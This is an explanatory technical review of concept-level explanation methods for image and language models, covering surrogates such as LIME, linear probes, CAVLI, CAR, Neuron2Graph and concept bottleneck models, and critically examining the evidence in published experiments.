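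ConLUX also beat rival concept methods at predicting whether a change to the input would alter the model's answer. For a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs, its combined explanations were right 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 for EAC, which gives weights to objects, and 79.3 for ConceptLIME. The changes in this test were edits to concepts, like those ConLUX fits its surrogates to. Han and colleagues' results suggest that a method has an advantage when the test changes resemble the ones it was fitted to.

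In one study, 18 graduate students saw an explanation of one image and predicted whether edited versions would keep the same label. When they answered that the label would stay, they were right 72.0 per cent of the time with ConLUX's version of Anchors and 63.9 per cent with EAC. When they were asked instead whether the label would change, 97.0 per cent of their "yes" answers were right with ConLUX's version of LORE and 82.8 per cent with EAC. These results are probably better evidence for the usefulness of rules, which answer this kind of question directly, whereas a reader has to work out the answer from weights. The study doesn't show that concepts are easier to use than superpixels, because both frameworks describe images in terms of concepts.

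The generator also makes ConLUX slow. When *Beyond Attribution* gave each method the same running time, ConLUX sometimes did worse than the other methods on short runs and overtook them only on longer ones.

Some methods of this kind use the network's internal activations. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) combines concept activation vectors with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. It explains single predictions, or whole classes of them, in terms of concepts. Kůr and colleagues describe another approach, which sets one of an autoencoder's concepts to zero and recalculates the output. They point out that this explains the output computed from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which may differ from the network's real output.

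These methods complement LIME applied to a concept score. For a doubtful "zebra" label, they could show that "striped" contributed to the label, and LIME could show that the stripe score came from the fence.

### CAVLI's overlap between two maps

Shukla, Bharati and Turk, in *CAVLI*, try to get from the two maps to a single measure of how much a decision depends on a concept. They reason that if a "buffalo" label depends on "grassland", the regions that matter for the label should also be the ones that the network associates with grassland. CAVLI draws one set of masks and fits two surrogates to it, one for the concept and one for the output. It then calculates the correlation γ between the two lists of weights and multiplies it by the output's sensitivity to the concept:

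concept dependency score = γ · s(x)

The sensitivity s(x), taken from TCAV, is the rate at which the output rises as the activations h(x) move along the concept activation vector v.

CAVLI also fits its concept surrogate to this sensitivity, s(x_z), rather than to the concept score, which can behave very differently. In the stripe-reading model, f rises by 1 for each unit of c regardless of which regions are visible, so the sensitivity is 1 for all four masks. The surrogate would then give both regions a weight of zero, although the body raises the stripe score by 3. The correlation would also be undefined, because one of the two lists is constant.

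This matters for the published experiments, which used the penultimate layer of three image classifiers. In such networks, the score for each class before the final conversion to probabilities is typically a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its sensitivity is the same for every image. The sensitivity of the probability does vary, and equals

s = p · (u − ū)

where p is the probability of the class, u is the product of v with that class's weights, and ū is the average of such products over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. At this layer, masks can change the sensitivity only by changing the class probabilities. If the experiments used probabilities, the concept map was therefore partly a copy of the output map, and some of the correlation came from the formula. Fitting the concept surrogate to c(x_z) would avoid this.

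Correlation is also a loose measure of overlap because it ignores the size of the weights. In the zebra example, the two regions have weights of 3 and 0.5 for the concept and 3 and 2.5 for the output. The correlation is exactly 1, as it is whenever there are only two regions and both lists rank them in the same order. A photograph with 50 superpixels is a less extreme case, but doubling every output weight would still not change its correlation. The product is also odd because a negative correlation and a negative sensitivity give a positive score.

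Multiplying by the sensitivity can distinguish the stripe-reading model from the direct model, which the maps can't. If v points exactly along the neuron that holds c, the sensitivity is 1 in the stripe-reading model and 0 in the direct model. In a real network, v is an estimate and may also overlap with other directions that affect the output.

Shukla and colleagues tested the score on 100 images per set by checking whether it agreed with TCAV. These are their averages for two concepts and the class "zebra":

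| Network | Stripes, CAVLI | Grassland, CAVLI | Stripes, TCAV | Grassland, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| InceptionNet | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

According to the paper's text, stripes had the highest CAVLI score for GoogleNet and ResNet, while InceptionNet associated zebras more with grassland. The table shows the opposite for all three networks, so either the text or the table is wrong. If the table is right, CAVLI and TCAV disagree about whether stripes or grassland matters more in two of the three networks. Even agreement would not be strong evidence, because CAVLI's calculation uses TCAV's sensitivities.

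They also trained a smile classifier on photographs of celebrities, chosen so that women smiled more often than men. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women and between 0.004 and 0.007 for the other three groups. Smiling women scored highest, as the bias in the training data would suggest, but the differences are tiny compared with the scores for zebras, and the researchers give no margin of error.

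Shukla (2025) later described the main limitation himself in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, explaining that overlapping regions show association, not causation. Skin colour and a smile both occupy the face, so a smile classifier could get a high score for each even if only one of them affects its answer. He adds that CAVLI can test only concepts the user has already defined. If grassland was not on the list, a high score for stripes would not reveal any influence grassland had.

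### Tracing a concept to training images

The same replacement works for methods that explain a model by its training data. These methods are usually used to find which training images most influenced an answer such as "zebra". Konz and colleagues instead joined a probe to the first layers of a network, treated the result as a small model that predicts a concept, and asked which images most influenced its predictions.

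They used TRAK, a method that estimates the influence τ(x, t; m) of a training image t on the prediction of a model m for a test image x. The influence of t on a concept is the average over test images, with the concept score c in place of an ordinary model:

τ_c(t) = average over x of τ(x, t; c)

TRAK requires several versions of the model, so the researchers trained 20 ResNet-18 classifiers from different random starting points, using a tenth of ImageNet, and gave each its own probe. The classifiers labelled about 45 per cent of test images correctly.

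For "snake", the most influential images at deep layers showed whole snakes, while those at an earlier layer showed textures common on snakes. For the pattern of fine detail beside a smooth area, the most influential images included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching on a baseball. These results fit the usual view that early layers respond to textures and later ones to objects.

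Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks and trained new probes. None of the removals changed the probes' accuracy for either concept. The researchers conclude that a network learns a concept from many examples rather than a few special ones. This evidence suggests that deleting the images TRAK ranks highest would do little to rid a network of an unwanted concept.

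The evidence is thin, however. The accuracy test for the detail pattern used only 20 images, so it could not detect a change of less than five percentage points. The researchers also suggest that most training images may teach a network enough about boundaries for a probe to detect this pattern.

The networks' training data contained about 2,200 photographs of snakes, less than a quarter of the largest number of images removed. If the removal took out most of the snake photographs, the networks formed features that can identify snakes after seeing almost none. If it left most of them in, the removal should have had little effect on accuracy. The probes could also still learn from all the snake photographs, because Konz and colleagues removed images only from the networks' training data.

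## How well do concept-level explanations find the evidence?

Explanations of a concept score are often easier to check than explanations of an output, because people can see where a concept such as stripes appears in a photograph but don't know in advance which parts a classifier used for "zebra". If a probe detects stripes properly, a map of what drives its score should mark them. Researchers have compared concept maps with the known positions of drawn shapes and retinal structures. The results vary widely, and some of the worst maps came from surrogates that seemed to fit very well.

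### Shapes in known places

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, applied occlusion to concept scores. They trained a linear probe on the last pooling layer of an image classifier. They then slid a black square 30 pixels wide across the image in steps of 10 pixels and recorded the probe's score at each position. The resulting map shows where covering the image changes the score. This method fits no surrogate and draws no random masks. It takes about 400 queries for an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for such networks.

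They compared these maps with two kinds based on gradients. Both kinds use only the tenth or so of neurons with the largest weights in the concept activation vector. Both add random noise to the image 15 times and compute how fast the activations of those neurons change with each pixel. One version averages the squares of these slopes and the other takes their variance. As the formulas are written, the slopes are computed for the activations rather than the probe's score, so a neuron that counts strongly against the concept could contribute as much to the map as one that counts for it.

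The researchers drew their own test images, modelled on photographs of skin lesions, in which signs of disease often overlap. Each image has a large shape on a black background, with small, partly transparent shapes of ten possible kinds inside it. The classifier had to distinguish two classes by their combinations of small shapes, such as a hexagon with a star for one class and a star with a tripod for the other. The researchers recorded each small shape's position as the smallest circle around it.

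To score a map, they kept its top 2 per cent of pixels and compared them with the circle. Recall is the share of the circle that these pixels cover. On the best network, the black square's recall averaged 68 per cent over the ten concepts, compared with 38 and 36 per cent for the gradient versions. A random 2 per cent of pixels would cover about 2 per cent of the circle, so all three did much better than chance. The black square's recall was above 80 per cent for most of the shapes that mattered to the classification.

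The maps were much less precise than these figures suggest. The best average intersection over union (IoU) was 26 per cent. IoU is the area shared by the marked pixels and the circle, divided by the total area they cover together. In a single image with a recall of 68 per cent and an IoU of 26 per cent, only about 30 per cent of the marked area would lie inside the circle. Some marking outside the circle is unavoidable, because a wide square can lower the score as soon as it touches the edge of a shape. The 2 per cent rule also marks the same area regardless of the shape's size.

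A map for "star" should also mark the star and not the hexagon beside it. The gradient maps often marked other shapes as well, and for some concepts they failed on almost every image. Lucieri and colleagues judged that the black square could separate even overlapping shapes, but they based this on looking at examples. A score for this separation would compare how much of the map falls on the star with how much falls on its neighbours.

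They tested three networks and found that the more complex ones produced better maps. They conclude that complex networks represent concepts more accurately, and they cite the accuracy of the probes as further evidence. Either that claim or the accuracies they list must be wrong, because the listed accuracies fall as complexity rises: 85.7 per cent for VGG16, the simplest network, 81.1 for ResNet-50, and 72.8 for SE-ResNeXt-50, which had the best maps.

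If the list is right, the least accurate probes produced the best maps. This is possible because a map depends only on how the score changes. Suppose a probe's logit for "star" is −1 for an image with a star and −3 when the black square covers the star. The map will mark the star correctly, even though the probe predicts "no star" both times. Lucieri and colleagues included such images in their averages.

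### When "sideburns" means a beard

The same researchers tried their method on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes. They trained a network to tell men from women, which it did with 98.6 per cent accuracy, and then trained probes for attributes such as "lipstick" and "bald". CelebA has no outlines of these features, so they judged the maps by eye.

The black-square maps for "lipstick" marked the lips, while the gradient maps often marked the cheeks too. For "bald", the black-square maps were almost perfect, although the probe often misclassified hats as baldness. The maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general and never sideburns specifically, and the maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely distinguished between the two.

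The concept map is useful to an engineer here because all the facial hair probes were more than 80 per cent accurate, and their accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. Many men with sideburns probably also have beards, in which case a beard detector would match the "sideburns" labels fairly well.

Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network learned only a general representation of facial hair, because the style of a beard doesn't help to tell men from women. That is plausible, but the maps can't confirm it, because the layer might contain separate information about sideburns that the probe missed. In either case, to confirm that the probe responds to beards, an engineer could compare its scores on photographs of men with sideburns and no beard and of men with a beard and no sideburns.

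The black square is also a less neutral filler on faces than on the drawn shapes, which already had a black background. Over a bald forehead, it may look like dark hair or a hat. The score for "bald" could then fall because the square adds evidence of hair, and the map would look just as convincing. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that covering part of an image can distort the prediction, and they suggest infilling as a remedy. Jain and colleagues later measured this distortion for black patches.

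### Concepts without a flat boundary

A linear probe can fail to detect a concept even when the network separates it clearly. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer needs a flat boundary between each pair of animals, but training doesn't require a single flat boundary between the striped animals and the plain ones. If the four animals occupy the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, no straight line separates striped from plain. A map of a linear probe's score would then explain a number that is barely related to stripes.

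Their method, CAR, measures instead how close an image's activations are to those of known examples. For activations h, the concept density is

ρ(h) = (average of κ(h, h⁺) over the positive examples) − (average of κ(h, h⁻) over the negative examples)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations of examples with and without the concept. The function κ measures closeness. A common choice is exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²), which is 1 when the two sets of activations are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The density is positive near striped examples and negative near plain ones, even if the striped examples form several separate clusters. A classifier built with the same κ then divides activation space into a part where the concept is present and a part where it is absent. The part where it is present is the concept activation region, which is a region of activation space and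 not of the picture.

To find out which pixels matter for a concept, Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the density ρ(h(x)) with Integrated Gradients, an ordinary attribution method. It needs a differentiable function, so it can't use the classifier's yes-or-no answer. LIME could use either, but the density may be hard for it to explain. If hiding half the picture moves the activations far from every example, the density will be close to zero whichever half is hidden. Crabbé and van der Schaar had a similar problem when they computed the density from only the examples that define the classifier's boundary, as most of the attributions vanished.

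With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, CAR's classifiers were more accurate than linear probes on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used for bottleneck models, especially in the deeper layers. On the birds, CAR's classifiers averaged 93 per cent accuracy in the second-to-last layer of an Inception network. The advantage was small on a ResNet-50, where CAR averaged 89 per cent and linear probes 87, each plus or minus one point.

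Crabbé and van der Schaar also calculated the share of each class's images that fall inside a concept's region. Across the bird species and attributes, this share correlated at 0.86 with the true share of images that show the attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. They conclude that CAR describes the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. The comparison is unfair, though, because TCAV measures whether strengthening a concept would raise the output, not how often the concept occurs.

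Their two tests of the pixel attributions are less direct. The first required the attributions for a concept to differ from those for the model's output, and the correlation between the two was below 0.25 in absolute value on every dataset. The second required two concepts to have similar attributions only if people would identify them from similar features. "Loop" and "curvature" in digits had a correlation of 0.71, and striped and solid backs in birds had a strong negative correlation. Most other pairs were weakly correlated. Neither test shows that an attribution marks the right place, and random noise would easily pass the first.

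The result for digits is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers gave every image of the same digit the same concept labels. Every 1, 4 and 7 is labeled as having a vertical line and no curve, and every other digit is labeled as having a curve and no vertical line. The labels for "vertical line" and "curvature" are therefore exact opposites. Every digit labeled as having a loop is also labeled as curved, so the labels alone could make the attributions for "loop" and "curvature" similar.

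The bird maps were never scored against outlines of the birds' parts. Crabbé and van der Schaar found by eye that some maps for breast colour marked pixels outside the breast. They suggest training the concept classifiers on images with the relevant part outlined.

In a separate check, they cut out the birds and pasted them onto random backgrounds. The correlation with the true shares fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, so the classifiers seem to depend mainly on the bird. The test can't show which part of the bird the classifiers use. As with the crows' black wings, a classifier could detect "white breast" by recognising the species from its head.

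For one of their concepts, the right inputs are known exactly. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer from a patient's age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which rate how abnormal the tissue looks. The concept was the cancer's grade, from 1 to 5, which doctors work out from the Gleason scores alone. For example, scores of 3 and 4 give grade 2, while 4 and 3 give grade 3. The attributions for the grades should therefore go to the two Gleason scores, and these were the most important inputs overall.

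This is encouraging, although a table with a handful of inputs is a much easier test than a photograph. The concept classifiers were between 90 and 100 per cent accurate, and Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as a sign that the network had learned the grading system on its own. A simpler explanation is that the network passes the Gleason scores on to its later layers, and the concept classifiers compute the grade from them.

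### A close fit and the wrong regions

Mollapour and colleagues fitted surrogates to concept scores from MedSAM and Qwen2.5-VL, so their experiment tests the regression step but provides no evidence about concepts inside a diagnostic network.

They used 40 photographs of retinas, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They divided each photograph into about seven superpixels and made 50 copies with different superpixels blacked out. Seven superpixels can be masked in only 128 ways. Testing all of them would have taken about two and a half times as many queries, but it would have eliminated the sampling noise and shown the effect of hiding each region in every combination, without a surrogate.

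The researchers compared several surrogates and two measures of a copy's distance from the original. Their final version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution of numbers into another. The table shows the average R² for four of the versions.

| Surrogate | Distance | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (ConceptLIME) | Cosine | 0.53 | 0.33 |
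| Weighted sum | Wasserstein | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees | Cosine | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Boosted trees (ConceptSMILE) | Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0.51 |

ConceptLIME, which is closest to ordinary LIME, does not explain almost half of the variation in MedSAM's scores and two thirds of that in Qwen's. Mollapour and colleagues attribute the trees' advantage to interactions between neighbouring regions. That is reasonable, but the trees may also have fitted noise.

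The R² formula in their paper sums over the same copies they used to fit the surrogate, and they do not mention separate copies for this comparison. All 50 masks are different, so a large enough collection of trees could reproduce any 50 scores exactly, even random ones. A weighted sum of seven regions is much less flexible, and would have an average R² of about 0.14 if fitted to 50 random scores by ordinary least squares.

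They report an R² for unseen copies only in a small experiment on one photograph, where they varied the contrast and simulated partial blinks. The surrogates for blood vessels and lesions mostly had a positive R². The surrogate for the optic disc sometimes had a negative one, meaning it predicted worse than always guessing the average score.

Mollapour and colleagues also checked whether the regions with high importance contained the right structure. One measure is the probability that a region with the structure ranks above a region without it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5. The table shows averages over the four collections for MedSAM with the final version of ConceptSMILE.

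| Concept | R² | Probability of ranking a right region above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Optic disc | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Blood vessels | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The concept with the best fit had the worst regions, and the reverse was true for the concept with the worst fit. The probability that a region with lesions ranked above one without them was below 0.5 in all four collections, so regions without lesions tended to rank higher. The corresponding probability ranged across collections from 0.21 to 0.67 for the optic disc and from 0.59 to 0.91 for blood vessels.

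With Qwen, the probabilities were between 0.48 and 0.56 in two of the collections, about the same as guessing. The published values for the other two collections are unusable because they are almost identical to numbers in the paper's R² table, which looks like a copying error.

A high R² for lesions means only that the trees reproduce MedSAM's lesion score, not that the score falls when a lesion disappears. The researchers came close to testing this when they measured the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence a mask hid and how much the score changed. For lesions, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66, but it was statistically significant in only two of the four collections. MedSAM's score therefore seems to depend on the lesions to some extent.

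This test uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. If blacking out a lesion often raised the lesion score, perhaps because a dark patch on a retina looks like a lesion, the correlation would still be positive, but a ranking by how far the score falls would put the lesions last. Mollapour and colleagues do not examine this possibility, but they could check in their existing scores whether hiding a lesion raised or lowered the lesion score, or repeat the experiment with a different filler.

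Another test resembles the problem of the hospital tag. The researchers added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to each photograph and compared the explanations before and after using the Jaccard index, where 1 means no change. Adding a date hardly changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, which scored at least 0.96. Adding the logo, which has nothing to do with blood vessels, changed its explanations for them much more, with scores of 0.25 to 0.43.

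The researchers had also hoped to include Google's Gemini, but their many queries with altered retinal images appeared to trigger the provider's restrictions, possibly because the queries resembled an automated attack. Anyone who wants to use LIME on a commercial model could have the same problem.

### Which words activate a neuron?

For text, an analyst can alter words and record a single neuron's activity. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Neuron2Graph, which produces rules for when a neuron becomes active. The paper applies the method to a six-layer language model of a type whose neurons are more likely than usual to respond to only one thing.

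The method starts from the 20 passages in the training data on which the neuron is most active and uses half of them to build the rules. For each passage, it finds the token with the highest activation and removes everything else. It then restores the preceding tokens one by one, moving backwards, until the activation is at least half its original value. This usually leaves a short phrase. The method can ignore later tokens because they don't affect earlier activations in this kind of model.

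Next, the method replaces each remaining token with a meaningless padding token and calculates its importance:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token replaced) / (original activation)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on "except" in the phrase "everyone except". If replacing "everyone" lowers the activation to 1, the importance of "everyone" is 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88. Foote and colleagues treat a token as necessary if its importance is above 0.75. This method applies occlusion to a neuron, so it can miss words that duplicate one another.

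A second language model then suggests replacements for the important words, such as "nobody" for "everyone". The method keeps a new phrase if the neuron's activation remains above half its previous level. This step shows how far the neuron generalises, which a map of one passage can't show. Finally, the method merges all the phrases into a graph, which in this example might show that the neuron is active on "except" after either "everyone" or "nobody".

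Such a graph can predict the neuron's activity on new text. Foote and colleagues tested these predictions on the ten passages they had held back, counting a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half its maximum. The table shows averages for 50 random neurons from each of three layers. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted.

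| Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 5 (last) | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The rules work well for the earliest layer, where neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in simple contexts. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract concepts; one in layer 3, for example, responds to text about software licences. Many different words can express such a concept, and ten passages contain only some of them. The graphs match exact tokens, so they miss any wording that wasn't in the passages or the suggested replacements.

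This is a better test than the comparison of R² values for retinal images, because the researchers didn't use the test passages to build the graph. It still favours the method, because the test passages, like those used to build the graph, come from the 20 that activate the neuron most. The results are therefore little evidence of how often a rule would wrongly predict firing in ordinary text. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that they left out weaker activations, and they cite earlier work on neurons that seemed to represent different concepts in different collections of texts.

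The method is fast enough to use on a whole model of this size. The researchers' longer paper, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), reports building graphs for all 18,000-plus neurons in the model in about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. An analyst can then search the graphs for a particular word, which is harder to do with descriptions in ordinary language.

### Probes and autoencoder features in text

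An analyst can explain a probe's score or a sparse autoencoder's feature in the same way, by recording that number instead of the neuron's activation. If the analyst also fits a surrogate instead of using one-by-one replacement, the method is LIME for a concept in text. The analyst must choose which token's score to explain, because a language model computes separate activations for each token. Using the highest score in the passage is risky because, if the passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge twice, removing one mention barely changes the highest score, and neither mention seems to matter. Explaining the score at one fixed token avoids this problem, provided that the masks never remove that token.

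Autoencoder features have a further complication, because their activity can't be negative. Suppose that a feature's activity on the token "Bridge" is

s = max(0, −3 + 2 · Golden + 2 · Gate)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. With both words, the activity is 1. With either word alone the sum is −1, so the activity is zero, as it is with neither. If all four masks count equally, a surrogate fitted to the activity gives each word a weight of 0.5, although removing either one lowers the activity by 1. The R² is only 0.67, because setting negative values to zero has created an interaction between the words.

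A surrogate fitted to the sum before this step gives each word a weight of 2 and has no error. In a passage that contains "Golden" but not "Gate", "Golden" still gets a weight of 2, while the feature stays at zero. As with logits, the analyst should therefore report the feature's actual activity next to the weights.

Foote and colleagues' test on new text would also be useful here. If the surrogate shows that a feature depends on "Golden" and "Gate", the analyst can write new sentences with one of the words, both or neither, and check whether the feature is active only when both are present.

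## When a concept explanation looks wrong, what is at fault?

Suppose an engineer trains a probe for "white tail" on one layer of a bird classifier, then uses LIME to explain its score for a photograph of a bald eagle. The explanation gives a large weight to the eagle's head, which is also white. An odd map like this can expose a real problem, as the "sideburns" maps that marked whole beards did. But there are four possible faults:

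- The surrogate fits badly. If the head and tail happened to disappear together in most of the masked copies, the regression could credit the head with the tail's effect.
- The masked images mislead the network. A grey patch over the head may make the picture look so little like a bird that the score for every bird concept falls.
- The probe learned a correlated cue. If most of the white-tailed birds in its training photographs were bald eagles, a white head was as good a clue as a white tail.
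- The network merges the two properties. The layer may hold one number for "white head or white tail" and nothing that separates them.

The explanation can't show which of these happened, because it contains only the weights. One network might have a neuron that is 1 when a white head is visible and another that is 1 when a white tail is visible, with a probe that adds them. A second network might have a single neuron that already holds this sum, which the probe copies. Both probes give every masked photograph the same score, so LIME returns the same weights, although the probe is at fault in the first case and the network in the second. A bad fit or a misleading patch could also produce those weights.

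| Possible fault | Test | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fits badly | Hide only the head; predict the scores of new masked copies | The surrogate's predictions are wrong |
| Masked images mislead | Change the filler; use real photographs with the head out of sight | The head's effect disappears |
| Probe learned a correlated cue | Retrain the probe on birds whose head and tail colours vary separately | The new probe detects white tails |
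| Network merges the properties | Retrain as above, also with probes that allow curved boundaries | Every probe on this layer fails |

### Checking the surrogate and the masks

One extra query is enough to check the weight the surrogate gives the head. If the surrogate predicts that hiding the head will lower the score by 2, but the score falls by only 0.1, the map is wrong about the head and there is no reason yet to suspect the probe.

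Changing the filler is a reasonable test of the masks, but real photographs are better because they need no filler. The engineer could collect photographs of bald eagles whose heads are hidden behind a branch. If the "white tail" score stays high for these, the grey patch was probably at fault.

For a linear probe on a convolutional layer, the engineer can also make a map without any masks. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, do this with simple arithmetic. Such a layer is a grid of positions with many activations at each, and the probe has a weight for every activation. Their map gives the position in row i and column j the value

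φᵢⱼ = b/P + Σₖ vₖᵢⱼ zₖᵢⱼ

where zₖᵢⱼ is the k-th activation at that position, vₖᵢⱼ is the probe's weight for it, b is the probe's constant and P is the number of positions. These values add up exactly to the probe's logit, so there is no surrogate that could fit badly. If this map marks the tail and LIME marks the head, the surrogate or the masks are the likeliest fault. The grid matches the photograph only loosely, though. Each activation in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the value at the tail's position may include evidence from elsewhere.

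The maps for probes that detect buildings often marked an upper corner of the picture. The researchers suspect that the probes used the corner to detect sky, and so to recognise outdoor scenes. Other ways of visualising the probes did not easily reveal this.

*Concept backpropagation* describes another check that needs no masks. It searches for a change s* to the input s that minimises

λ₁ · |P(L(s + s*)) − o| + λ₂ · (size of the change)

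where L computes the layer's activations, P is the probe, o is the score that the engineer wants to reach, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between reaching it and leaving the input alone. The engineer could start from a dark eagle and ask for a high "white tail" score. If the search whitens the head, the head does affect the score.

With images, small changes to the pixels can raise the score while looking like faint noise, so the method instead changes the image's compressed code in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. This brings back a version of the filler problem, because an autoencoder trained mostly on bald eagles may whiten the head and tail together regardless of what the probe uses. Different balances between λ₁ and λ₂ also produced very different pictures from the same item of clothing. In a simplified chess game, the search often added pieces unrelated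 to the concept, apparently because legal positions are hard to search.

The method's clearest result comes from tabular housing data, where the concept was the number of bedrooms per person. In three of five examples, the search also raised the total number of rooms, which is not part of the concept. *Concept backpropagation* interprets this as entanglement in the network. But a probe that had learned a correlation between rooms and bedrooms would produce the same result, so the method can't distinguish between the last two faults in the table.

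### A horse probe that never saw a horse

If the head still matters after these checks, the engineer should examine the probe. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on new examples, but this can be misleading. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, on activations from a ResNet-50, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected 50 photographs that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to tell these from other photographs without the object. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any photographs of horses, and might have learned to detect pastures.

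On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74 per cent. The paired probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

The researchers conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations. The experiment doesn't fully support this. The ordinary probe selected the training examples for the misaligned one, so some similarity between the two was inevitable. Some of those examples may also have shown cows or dogs, whose legs and fur are weak evidence of a horse rather than just background. But if a probe can reach 74 per cent without any examples of the concept, an accuracy of about 80 per cent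 is poor evidence that a probe detects the concept it is named after.

More direct evidence comes from replacing the background of each test photograph with a random image that did not contain the object. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column gives the share of the map's positive values that fell on the object.

| Probe | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background | Positive evidence on the object |
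|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the ordinary and outline probes, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the ordinary probes were almost useless without their usual backgrounds. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the pasted pictures confusing the network itself. The scores in the last column are hard to judge in absolute terms because a map spread evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the object fills, and the researchers don't report that share.

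Two changes to the probes helped. The first was to use the same weights at every position, so that a horse on the left counts as much as a horse on the right. This also leaves far fewer weights to fit, which makes the probe less likely to pick up an accidental cue. The second was to train the probe to make its map match the object's outline. These probes had the best accuracy on random backgrounds but the worst on ordinary ones, and they tended to favour textures, such as shiny metal for "car". Averaging the two kinds of probe kept most of both advantages. More training photographs also helped most probes, but none became fully aligned with its concept.

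### Is it the probe or the network?

Retraining the probe can also show whether the network is at fault. The engineer needs birds whose head and tail colours vary separately, such as white-tailed eagles, which have brownish heads, and Brahminy kites, which have white heads and chestnut tails. If a new probe on the same layer detects white tails in species it was not trained on, the layer already contained the information and the old probe was at fault.

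If the new probe fails, the conclusion is less certain. The layer may have merged the two properties, or there may have been too few photographs. The layer may also hold the information in a form that no flat boundary can separate, as with the stripes in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example of four animals. An earlier layer may still keep the two properties apart.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied merging by training three networks on drawings of coloured shapes. The first network saw every combination of colour and shape. The second saw drawings where only triangles could be red, and the third saw drawings where every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red. The concept activation vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a little in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to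 each other as repeatedly computed vectors for "red" were to one another.

High similarity between two concept probes is a useful warning, but it does not prove that the network merges the concepts. Probes for "red" and "triangle" trained on the same pictures of red triangles would be similar on any network. A test for merging needs probes whose training examples include red squares and blue triangles.

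Each shape could have only one colour, so the vectors for colours also pointed partly away from one another. The vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". A probe for "white tail" could likewise partly detect the absence of brown.

### Bottleneck models that use the whole bird

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from its concept scores, so a score that depends on the wrong part of the picture also affects the output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found early signs of such scores in bird models like those of Koh and colleagues. The gradient-based maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods tried. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that gradient-based methods may be ill-suited to concept layers, so the maps themselves might have been wrong.

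In another experiment, which did not depend on maps, they trained models to grade knee x-rays through a bottleneck with only one of the ten clinical concepts. Predicting severity from the true value of a single concept gave a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and severity together had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so the concept scores in these models must have carried extra information about severity. That information is unlikely to be just a finer measurement of the same concept, because models that learned to predict the concept without being trained on severity had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, close to those for the true values.

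A map in the right place can be misleading too. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that concepts with similar scores often have similar maps, as "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" did in one model. Someone who saw only the breast map might think the model had used the right evidence, although it used the same pixels for the bill.

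The training labels may be partly responsible. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compares chest x-ray models trained on two kinds of concept label. When all the images in a class had the same labels, the maps for different concepts were very similar. When each image had its own labels, the maps differed clearly between concepts, though several still fell outside the right areas. The bird models were also trained on labels shared by a whole class.

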